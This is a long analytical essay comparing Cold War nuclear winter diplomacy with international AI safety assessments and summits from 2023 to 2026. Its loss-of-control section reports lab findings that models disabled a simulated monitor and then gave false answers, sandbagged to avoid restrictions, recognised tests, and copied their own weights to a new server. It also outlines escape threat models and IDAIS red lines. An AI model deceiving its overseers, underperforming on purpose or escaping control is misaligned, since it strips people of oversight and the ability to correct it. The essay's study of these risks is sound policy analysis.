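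Research slowed after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Stenchikov used a modern climate model to simulate a war between the United States and Russia. In the simulation, 150 million tons of soot entered the upper atmosphere and cooled the world by an average of 7 to 8 °C. The soot stayed up for years, longer than in the models of the 1980s, which did not extend high enough to follow it as it warmed and rose. Related studies of a war between India and Pakistan found that far fewer weapons could still harm harvests worldwide.

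These results depend on how much soot gets that high. In 2018 a team led by Jon Reisner at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory simulated the fires from an Indian–Pakistani war and found that most of the soot stayed too low to cause lasting cooling. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, writes that university scientists have generally predicted severe effects while scientists at the weapons laboratories have doubted them, and attributes much of this split to the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons. The pattern is real, but it does not show which side is right, because a critic with an interest in the answer can still be correct about how much of a modern city burns.

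The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which Congress requested, did not choose between the two. The committee did no modelling, but it proposed four scenarios for others to use, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, and recommended running different models on the same inputs. Uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosions to the harvests, and the committee found it especially large for the fires and for how societies would respond. According to Ross, most studies agree that the world will cool substantially if large amounts of soot reach the upper atmosphere. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

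In the 1980s, Americans proposed to the Soviets that several models be run with the same inputs, but the CIA reported that Moscow did not favour the idea. Soviet scientists were at first interested in joint experiments, but their superiors apparently vetoed them. The CIA thought Moscow feared an embarrassing result, since its public position was that scientists had already proved nuclear winter.

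### What each government knew of the other's belief

Scientists on both sides had publicly agreed about nuclear winter by the end of 1983, but a year later the CIA still described Soviet leaders' private views on it as "not known". Velikhov claimed to have briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the general staff, which suggests only that they had heard of nuclear winter. Because Soviet leaders had essentially the same scientific information as American leaders, the CIA's analysts guessed that they expected some cold and darkness but not the end of life on Earth.

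In the same assessment, the analysts expected no change in Soviet nuclear forces, partly because the science was not yet convincing and, "more important", because Soviet leaders saw no response to nuclear winter in American weapons programmes. If they were right, each government was looking at the other's weapons for signs that it feared nuclear winter and finding none. Neither could tell whether the other was unconvinced or unwilling to act first.

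Weinberger's report to Congress supports the American half of this. If Moscow thought the issue might affect its strategy or forces, he wrote, "those views have so far been hidden from us". He also wrote that all the nuclear powers should share an understanding of whatever the science eventually showed, which is close to asking for common knowledge. But he put the blame entirely on the Soviets, who would have learned little about American fear from his report.

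Weinberger argued that the possible effects on the climate only strengthened the case for existing policy. A strong deterrent would prevent the war and therefore the smoke. He said that new weapons would start fewer fires because they were more accurate and less powerful, and that the United States did not target populations. He also argued that the missile defence programme might reduce the damage more than any cuts Moscow was likely to accept. A government could have made these arguments whether or not it believed in nuclear winter.

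Some of these arguments were weak. Many military and industrial targets are in or near cities, so attacking them would burn cities even if the attacker did not mean to kill civilians. Missile defence would also have had to work extremely well to prevent a nuclear winter. If it stopped 90% of the 10,400 weapons in the TTAPS base case, about 1,000 would still explode, within the range that Sagan considered dangerous. When the CIA considered Soviet defences, it said that preventing a nuclear winter would require a much more extensive system than protecting military targets.

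American spending on research was better evidence of concern. The Defense Department's research budget for the subject rose from $400,000 in 1983 to a planned $2.5 million in 1986. The increase showed that officials took the question seriously enough to study it, though the budget was tiny compared with the cost of the weapons. Some internal papers gave graver warnings than Weinberger's report. The National Security Archive (2022) has published a 1984 Defense Nuclear Agency briefing that warned of "atmospheric trauma", and a 1988 study by several agencies that projected severe disruption of food supplies. But these papers could not reassure Soviet leaders who had not seen them.

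Nuclear winter also gave each government a reason to hide any fear of it. Deterrence depended on the threat of large-scale nuclear retaliation. The CIA pointed out that this threat became less believable if retaliating would freeze the country that did it. But the Soviet government also had a reason to publicize the danger, whether or not it believed in it, because it hoped to stop new American missiles. American silence and Soviet speeches were therefore both weak evidence of what each government believed.

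The CIA listed some signs that would be harder to fake. Soviet civil defence planned for about 30 days of fallout, so if officials began storing enough food for a year, that might mean nuclear winter had started to influence them. A larger role for the state weather service, whose scientists knew more about climate than Aleksandrov's group, might mean the same. In late 1984 the analysts reported no such shift. Their list also suggests what either government could have shown the other to make its fear believable.

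Mutual belief mattered less for preventing a first strike than it does in a race. A leader who thinks that even a successful first strike would ruin his own country has a reason not to launch one, whatever his rival believes. Ross calls this idea "self-assured destruction". Mutual belief mattered more for cutting arsenals, because a government that cut alone might leave itself exposed to a rival that was less afraid of nuclear winter.

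### Velikhov's committee and the seismic stations

Velikhov also set up and led the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat, which he founded in the spring of 1983 after Reagan's speech on missile defence. Its members were mostly senior figures in the Academy, according to the American Institute of Physics. The committee wrote to the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether American scientists had changed their minds about missile defence since the 1960s. They had not, and the Federation's leaders went to Moscow and Tbilisi for talks that November, as Frank von Hippel recalls in *When Soviet and American Scientists Worked Together* (To Save the World).

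This was another Track 2 dialogue, and the Americans did not know how much influence their hosts had. Velikhov got Konstantin Chernenko, the Soviet leader in 1984, to sign letters to Sagan and to the physicist Richard Garwin, according to Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*. He also accompanied Gorbachev to London that year (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). But von Hippel says in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021) that his group had never heard of Gorbachev, and learned only after he took power that Velikhov was advising him.

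Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, partly on the grounds that it could not verify a ban. In May 1986 Velikhov's Academy agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to let American seismologists set up stations around the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. In return, Soviet seismologists would get stations around the American test site in Nevada. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Council, led the project, which needed about $1 million. The first instruments were running in Kazakhstan in July.

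Foreigners with recording equipment near a secret test site were much better evidence of Soviet intentions than another speech about a test ban, because a government that planned to cheat would have had more to lose by letting them in. Western governments had asked for such access for decades, and Soviet negotiators had treated it as espionage. But the evidence was limited, because there were no Soviet tests to record while the moratorium lasted, and after it ended in February 1987 the Soviet authorities made the Americans switch off their instruments during tests. The stations did record earthquakes and, in September 1987, some chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons that the two sides had arranged. These records helped show how well the local rock carried seismic waves.

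The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and suspected the Soviets of exceeding the limit. An explosion in Kazakhstan produced stronger seismic signals than an equal explosion in Nevada, so a legal Soviet test could look illegal to anyone who estimated its size with the formula for Nevada.

The two governments addressed this themselves in the Joint Verification Experiment. The United States exploded a nuclear device in Nevada on 17 August 1988 while Soviet scientists measured it, and the Soviet Union did the same in Kazakhstan for American scientists on 14 September. The Americans favoured burying a cable near the bomb and calculating the explosion's power from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable, while the Soviets preferred seismic measurements. Both sides used both methods, so each could check its measurements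 of a test against the other's. They signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December.

The experiment got further than the nuclear winter research because both governments had agreed to take part and an explosion gives a result the same day. Neither government had to work out what the other privately thought about the explosion's power. The subject was also much easier, because scientists can measure a bomb's yield but could not burn a hundred cities to test predictions about the smoke.

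### Did nuclear winter help to end the arms race?

In a 2000 interview, Gorbachev said that Russian and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus for the Soviet side to act. Von Hippel told Retro Report much the same about him. Eduard Shevardnadze, Gorbachev's foreign minister, recalled more generally that leading scientists had warned of nuclear disaster and that "nuclear disarmament was mandatory", in an interview quoted in Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*. Gorbachev's and Shevardnadze's recollections deserve some weight because the two men made the decisions. But they were speaking years later, when having listened to scientists reflected well on them, and neither linked the theory to a particular concession.

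Reagan also mentioned nuclear winter. In a newspaper interview in February 1985, he recalled that a volcanic eruption had once caused a year without a summer, and asked what a whole nuclear exchange would do. He said a war might end with no victory for anyone "because we would wipe out the Earth as we know it". This was an unusually clear public statement of fear, but he used it to defend his own policies, including missile defence. KAUST's article on Stenchikov goes too far in claiming that the scientists' agreement helped persuade Reagan that a nuclear war could not be won, since he had been saying so before the Washington conference. The claim is more plausible for Gorbachev, who endorsed that view in 1985, after Velikhov had begun advising him.

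Historians disagree about the influence of nuclear winter partly because they are measuring different effects. In *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), Lawrence Badash describes how the Defense Department used the finding to argue for the arms build-up already under way. In *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (2014), which ISSF has reviewed, Paul Rubinson argues that the theory mattered to the protest against nuclear weapons in both countries. Both can be right, because a theory can give protesters a strong argument, and even change how people talk about war, without changing how many missiles a government buys.

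Other causes explain the agreements of 1987 and 1991 at least as well. Gorbachev wanted to spend less on weapons, and American missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Chernobyl had shown him how much damage a single reactor could do. Reagan disliked nuclear weapons, and by 1987 he had a Soviet partner who would accept inspections. The science had also become less alarming by then, which makes it harder to see why its influence would have peaked that year, although leaders may remember the first warning and miss the corrections.

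The agreements do not look like attempts to prevent nuclear winter. The 1987 treaty removed only a few percent of the two countries' warheads. START I, in 1991, let each side keep 6,000 under its counting rules, three times the upper end of Sagan's range for the nuclear winter threshold.

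## The Bletchley summit and the International AI Safety Report

The main international assessment of AI risks began with a request from governments, unlike the first studies of nuclear winter, which no government commissioned. The request was made at a summit on AI safety that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, and Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, spoke at the opening session. Their governments, 26 others and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

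The signatories agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also agreed that substantial risks could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which roughly means systems that pursue something other than what people wanted. One reason they gave was that nobody fully understands what such models can do.

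The signatories did not quite agree that losing control of AI could itself be catastrophic. The words "catastrophic" and "control" appear in separate sentences, and the text neither defines control nor mentions the difficulty of regaining it. The word "unintentional" suggests an accident, but the signatories were "especially concerned" about fields such as cybersecurity and biotechnology, where an obvious fear is that criminals or terrorists will use a system that follows their instructions. Chinese and American officials could have accepted every word while worrying about different things.

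Still, each government saw the other accept the same words, so it became common knowledge that both had professed some fear of advanced AI. Neither could tell how much the other meant it, because signing required almost nothing of either. The declaration set no limit on training or releasing any model and left each country free to make policies that suited its "national circumstances".

The summit's second day was more practical. Its main result was *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement that lists ten countries, the European Union and ten AI companies that agreed on the importance of governments and developers working together. The list includes neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company.

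### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Three more summits followed, and at each one the governments issued new texts.

| Text | What it says about catastrophe or control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm is possible, and "issues of control" are a risk | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul Declaration of leaders, May 2024 | Safety is a goal alongside innovation and inclusivity | Signed | Did not sign |
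| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | AI that evades human oversight could pose "severe risks" | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | AI should be safe, with no warning of catastrophe or lost control | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | AI should be "secure, trustworthy and robust" | Signed | Signed |

The ministers who met in Seoul went further than the Bletchley signatories. According to a British government press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they agreed to develop shared thresholds for judging when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without precautions. One such capability was evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. This was more specific than anything in the Bletchley text, and it could have led to a "stop if the system does X" rule, which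 can still work when there is a little doubt.

But the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries and the European Union as signatories, but not China. The leaders' text, which the Australian Government published as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists only ten countries and the European Union, the same governments listed for Bletchley's second day. The leaders also promised to support AI safety institutes and build networks between them, according to the text Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. Washington could learn little about Chinese fears from these documents, although Beijing could read in them what the United States and its partners feared.

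In Paris the two countries reversed positions. China and about 60 other signatories endorsed a statement calling for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical and safe, while the new Trump administration refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation could "kill a transformative industry", as Gizmodo's *JD Vance Tells World to Shove It* reports. He also told the summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration* interpreted his remark that partnering with "authoritarian" regimes never pays off as a jibe at China.

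Vance's speech is fairly good evidence that the administration did not share the fear expressed at Bletchley, but its refusal to sign the Paris statement is much weaker evidence. The statement praised the earlier summits' work on safety without repeating their warnings, so a government could have rejected it while fearing a loss of control. Britain also refused to sign, saying that the text did not do enough to address national security. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity".

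Both rivals signed again in New Delhi, where 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration without concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Agreeing that AI should be secure and robust did not mean professing a fear of losing control, because an unreliable chatbot fails that standard too. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift from "AI safety" towards adoption and economic development. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, welcomed the change in the summit's name from "AI Safety" to "AI Impact", according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*.

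The American signature is therefore better evidence of what Washington will tolerate than of what it believes. Brookings infers that the United States may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global institutions. The number of signatories roughly tripled in a little over two years, but the two rivals signed together only at the start and end of that period, and the final text was much vaguer. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*.

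### How the report is made

The Bletchley signatories also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks. The British government commissioned a "State of the Science" report for this purpose, a minister told the UK Parliament. It asked Yoshua Bengio to lead the work. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his research on neural networks. The report later became the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain's AI Security Institute still provides its secretariat, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026).

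Bengio led a team of more than 30 writers for the 2026 edition. Outside specialists reviewed early chapter drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to companies, civil society groups, a group of senior scientists and an Expert Advisory Panel. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of the panel.

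The governments' nominees can comment on the text but cannot block it. The writing team had full discretion over the content, and Bengio and colleagues used the reviewers' comments "where appropriate". Their account of the process does not mention a vote or a way for a nominee to record a dissent. They acknowledge that contributors differ on some points, but this does not show whether the Chinese nominee accepted the chapter on loss of control.

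The report opens with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government that supported it. This lets the writers reach conclusions that governments have not endorsed, and lets governments support the report without being held to those conclusions. It also limits what a rival can learn from the list of participants. China's nomination of a panel member shows that Beijing thought the work worth following, and probably that Chinese officials knew what was in the draft, but the Americans cannot infer that those officials agreed with it.

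### Approval line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) ties governments much more closely to the text. It publishes long reports, each with a short summary for policymakers. Delegates from the member governments review the summary line by line with the scientists present, and it cannot be published until all the delegates accept it. The scientists remain responsible for its accuracy. Governments also help choose the questions and review the drafts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026).

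In Madrid in 1995, delegates argued at length about one adjective before accepting that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had pressed for weaker wording. Under this procedure, a delegate who accepts a sentence does so in front of every other government. Circulating a draft to nominees cannot make each government's acceptance public in this way.

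A government can still approve a sentence without acting on it. In 2007 the American and Chinese delegations both approved a summary stating that global warming was "unequivocal" and that human activity had very probably caused most of the recent warming. The United States had already rejected the Kyoto Protocol's binding limits on emissions, and China, as a developing country, was exempt from them. Neither accepted such limits afterwards. This fits the theory, because climate change is a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gains by continuing to burn coal, whatever the others do. Line-by-line approval might achieve more for AI if each government would prefer joint restraint to racing alone.

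It would also be slow. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports, so an AI panel on that schedule that began work at Bletchley would finish its first round in about 2030. A single determined government could delay or weaken the text, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. Governments can also withdraw. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

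Bengio's procedure is looser than the IPCC's, which let the 2026 edition appear without American support. Under the IPCC's rules, the authors would probably have had to weaken the chapter on loss of control or publish no report.

### China and the United States in the report's editions

An interim edition came out in May 2024, a few days before the Seoul summit, and both the United States and China had nominated members of its panel. The full report followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. It drew on 100 experts from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, according to Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*. Both countries took part again, and the American nominee came from the Department of Commerce. The work took place under President Joe Biden, but the report appeared nine days after Donald Trump returned to office.

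AI was changing too fast for a yearly report, so Bengio's team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025, one on new capabilities and the other on safeguards. The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

The United States is no longer among the countries and organisations behind the report's advisory panel. The 2026 edition lists 32 of them, one fewer than the year before, and still includes China. Bengio confirmed that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version, and said that broader international agreement would be better. The Department of Commerce did not explain the decision.

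Beijing would find this refusal hard to interpret. The administration might have objected to the findings, or it might have wanted no part in another international project, whatever it found. Kratsios's remarks in New Delhi two weeks later gave some support to both explanations. He complained about policy that focused on "safety and speculative risks", but he also said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Ignorance of the evidence is an unlikely reason, because American officials had read enough of the drafts to comment on them.

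The lists of contributors show that scientists from both countries kept working together. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, were senior advisers. All three have also signed blunter warnings with Bengio in their own names. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, helped write the report with people from Stanford, Harvard and Princeton.

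The US government did not take part, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the industry reviewers. No large Chinese developer was a reviewer, even though the Chinese government took part and the report lists models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 among its examples. Chinese laboratories may know of failures in their own systems that the authors had no chance to consider, and a joint assessment is less convincing if one side's developers have not checked it.

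### Loss of control in the 2026 edition

Bengio and colleagues argue in their chapter on loss of control that it could happen only if AI systems had the ability to undermine human control, they tended to use that ability, and people deployed them where they could do serious damage.

Most of the evidence about ability comes from laboratory experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about what they had done. In other tests, models scored worse than usual after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested. One OpenAI model, given tasks that made no sense, wrote in its working notes that this was possibly "a clue for a policy test". If a model behaves differently in tests, its developers may not discover what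 it can do until people are using it.

A system that escaped would also have to keep itself running. The models in the studies could do some of the necessary steps but not others, such as passing the identity checks that companies require before renting out computing power. In one laboratory study, a model copied what it took to be its own code and weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) to a new server. The agents of 2025 could reliably complete some programming jobs that would take a person about half an hour, but not longer ones. The length of the tasks that agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

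To explain why a system might turn such abilities against its users, the International AI Safety Report describes how training can go wrong. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a computer game, always placing the coin in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, people rewarded AI systems for answers that seemed right. The systems became better at convincing people but no more accurate. None of these systems was dangerous, but all had learned something other than what their designers intended.

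The danger also depends on what people let a system do. An agent with access to cloud computers has more ways to escape than a customer service chatbot, and an agent that helps run a power grid could do more harm. Bengio and colleagues add that economic and strategic pressure may lead developers to cut back on safeguards that are expensive or slow to build. This is the closest the chapter comes to discussing a race between two governments. Such pressure gives each government a reason to worry about the other's haste as well as its own.

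The International AI Safety Report concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed for a loss of control, although relevant abilities are improving. Its conclusions about the future are much less certain. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report attributes this disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will use it. It gives no probability of its own and finds too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour seen in laboratories would develop into a real loss of control.

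That caution is scientifically sensible and also useful diplomatically. In 1958 the Geneva experts gave both governments a firm figure of five kilotons, and the Soviets became suspicious when the Americans tried to revise it. Bengio's team revises its findings every year and openly states their weaknesses, so a changed finding looks routine and gives neither government much reason to suspect a trick.

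But the same caution makes the report a weak basis for shared belief. Two governments can read it, each knowing that the other has read it, and still estimate the danger very differently. An official who wants to race can cite the conclusion that current systems cannot escape control, and one who wants to slow down can cite the models that disabled their monitors. The chapter also gives no warning sign that both governments could treat as a reason to stop. The International AI Safety Report says it remains difficult to decide at what level of risk governments should make precautions compulsory, so the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul were still unsettled almost two years later.

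Some of the reassurance also went out of date quickly, because the February edition uses only evidence published before December 2025 and so omits the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real computer systems. Those incidents do not prove that a catastrophic loss of control is near, but a government that bases its view of AI agents on that edition is relying on experiments with older models.

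### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created another body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members were to serve for three years, independent of any government, institution or company. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, compared it to the IPCC, according to Mint. But member governments, which approve the IPCC's summaries, have no such power over the new panel's reports.

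Governments had disagreed about this when they negotiated the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The developing countries wanted governments to guide the panel loosely and wanted more say in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone wanted to keep the panel independent of large technology firms, although four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones. The negotiators could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel's working methods open.

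When the General Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries, including China, approved the list. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. Assembly votes are public, so every government knew where the United States and China stood on the panel. The votes don't show what either government thinks about losing control of AI. China generally prefers to discuss AI at the UN, where it can count on many developing countries for support, so it would have reason to back the panel even if it expected no danger from AI.

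The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and plans a fuller one for 2027, according to NDTV's *UN Report Sees Enormous Potential Benefits And Big Risks From AI*. The report covers the economy, human rights, culture and child safety as well as security, so a smaller share of it is about loss of control than in Bengio's earlier report. The panel found that reliable methods for keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, from dpa-AFX, reports that scientists cannot guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and that there is growing evidence that they sometimes do not.

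These findings are compatible with the February edition's, though they sound more alarming. An agent that disobeys an instruction has not necessarily escaped control, and people can usually switch it off. The panel's finding about methods is more troubling because it concerns the systems developers are trying to build next.

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-chairs the panel, said that it included a finding only if there was broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This should make the findings harder to dismiss as the opinion of a worried minority. But the other co-chair is Bengio, so the two assessments share a leading scientist. They also draw on much of the same research, much as Soviet climate models in the 1980s borrowed American estimates of smoke. Their agreement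 is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate studies, although the panel's 40 members have more power to restrain a chair than reviewers who can only comment.

Ressa called the report "the moment the world stops being able to say it didn't know". The UN had sent it to all 193 member states before they met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. After that, a government could hardly claim that it had not received the warning, or assume that its rival had not. But everyone in Geneva also knew that a state could receive the report and ignore it.

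American officials had already made their view of such work clear. In February Kratsios said the Global Dialogue was one of the forums that maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". On 25 June, six days before the report came out, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg unveiled a Declaration on AI Opportunity in Washington and said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". He was speaking at a meeting of countries that cooperate with the United States on technology supply chains, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

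The Chinese evidence points the other way but is thinner. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's warning that scientists cannot rule out a catastrophe as AI grows more capable, either through human misuse or by AI acting "on its own". Chinese state media would probably not have carried this if the leadership found it unwelcome. But the article is in English, for foreign readers, and includes no comment from a Chinese official. An American analyst could reasonably conclude that Beijing is happy for foreigners to hear the warning, but could not tell from the article whether Beijing believes it.

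### Whether the two governments use the assessments

A government could show that it takes these assessments seriously by relying on them in a law, a budget or an order to a laboratory. Citing them would not be enough, since the February edition contains findings that suit almost any policy. It would be informative if a government used the evidence about deceptive models to justify a precaution that put it at some disadvantage.

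The governments closest to the report have praised it in general terms. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. The British minister called it an essential tool for policymakers, and the Indian minister expected it to help shape national strategies. No American or Chinese minister wrote a foreword to that edition.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, also treats loss of human control as a risk of AI. The framework is better evidence of official concern than a seat on an advisory panel, because Chinese standards bodies wrote it for domestic use. They may not have taken the idea from Bengio's report, since Chinese scientists had been discussing the danger for years. For an American official, though, where the idea came from matters less than whether it slows down any Chinese laboratory.

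The clearest recent sign from Washington is its response to a French proposal in the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that does not include China. In September and October 2026, France tried to set up a G7 working group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Anne Le Hénanff, the French digital minister, told the French Senate that the United States would not join a statement with the other six and had asked to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* (2026). An anonymous White House representative said the plan was vague and would create unnecessary bureaucracy.

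The American request suggests that the US government is studying the risks, which it would have little reason to do if it had no concern about them. It also suggests that American officials trust their own tests more than a joint report, and Chinese officials may well feel the same about theirs. National testing has advantages, because a government can demand information from its own laboratories that Bengio's volunteers never see. But if the American assessment finds a serious danger and stays secret, it may alarm American officials while Chinese officials learn nothing from it.

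## Statements by the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists can write a joint warning without governments commissioning or approving it. Since 2023, Chinese and Western scientists, with some former officials and company executives, have written five such warnings at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Like the Pugwash conferences, IDAIS is an unofficial, or Track 2, dialogue, so its participants don't commit any state to anything.

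Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang called the first meeting with Russell's research centre at Berkeley, the non-profit FAR AI and the Ditchley Foundation (Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023)). The Safe AI Forum, which began as a FAR AI project, now runs the series with different partners each time. Silicon UK reports that a non-profit in Berkeley supports it. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* names hosts for the Venice and Shanghai meetings but no donors, though a suspicious official on either side would probably want to know who paid.

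The participants usually write their statement during the meeting. In London in 2026 they drafted and signed it over three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). IDAIS publishes lists of signatories but no votes or dissents, and anyone who disagrees can decline to sign. More than 20 experts attended the first meeting and only some of them signed, according to Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded. A "consensus" claimed in a statement is therefore a consensus only among those who signed it.

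### From Ditchley to London

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, and its statement came out on 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. The signatories saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether", much plainer wording than anything the governments endorsed at Bletchley. They asked governments to register models above a certain capability level, monitor large data centres and set red lines. A system that crossed a red line would have to be shut down immediately, along with every copy. They also wanted leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

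The second meeting, in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, said what the red lines should be. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five:

1. Replication or improvement: unless people expressly approve and help, an AI system should be unable to make copies or better versions of itself. The line also covers building new systems that are at least as capable.
2. Power seeking: no AI system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
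3. Weapons: no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. Cyberattacks: no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Deception: no AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other lines.

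The weapons line is mostly about misuse, while the lines on replication, power and deception directly concern loss of control. The deception line also supports the others, because a test is useless if the model can fool the tester. The lines are "stop if the system does X" rules, which can tolerate some doubt between rivals better than a sliding scale can. But the words "unduly" and "substantially" leave a lot of room for interpretation. A Chinese and an American inspector could examine the same model and honestly disagree about whether it had gained too much influence. Even the replication line, the clearest of the five, allows a laboratory to have AI write much of the code for its next model as long as people approve and help.

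The signatories proposed that developers should have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. They also proposed that a country lose access to global markets if an international audit found its rules inadequate. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown any interest in submitting to such an audit.

In Venice, on 5–8 September 2024, the participants discussed how states could prepare for an emergency and check each other's claims. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes that each state first set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents. These authorities would then meet in an international body and agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response). Developers of the most capable models would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative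 argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe.

The Venice signatories also called for research into verification, funded by many governments and philanthropists so that no one country controlled it. The first aim was to let a state check a developer's test results without exposing the developer's secrets. Later, the same methods might let one state check another's claims, including its declarations of large training runs. The candidate methods were independent audits, software that records what was done, and mechanisms built into AI chips. If any of these methods worked, other governments would have much more reason to believe a government that said it had stopped a training run, because lying would be risky.

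The signatories wanted states to cooperate on safety while keeping that cooperation separate from their competition over capabilities. This separation is hard to maintain because a convincing warning about a dangerous model also reveals what the model can do.

Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that statements before the Shanghai meeting of 22–25 July 2025 had mostly treated loss of control as a future risk. In Shanghai, the signatories wrote that some current systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts at safety and control. They called for safety testing and monitoring before and after release, red lines that an international body could help verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

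The Shanghai statement went further than the *International AI Safety Report*, whose 2026 edition found too little evidence to tell whether such behaviour would develop into loss of control. Bengio signed the statement and chaired the report. The two are compatible, since a model that can sabotage a monitor in a laboratory may still be unable to escape the laboratory. Still, an official who read only the statement would probably be more worried than the evidence at the time justified.

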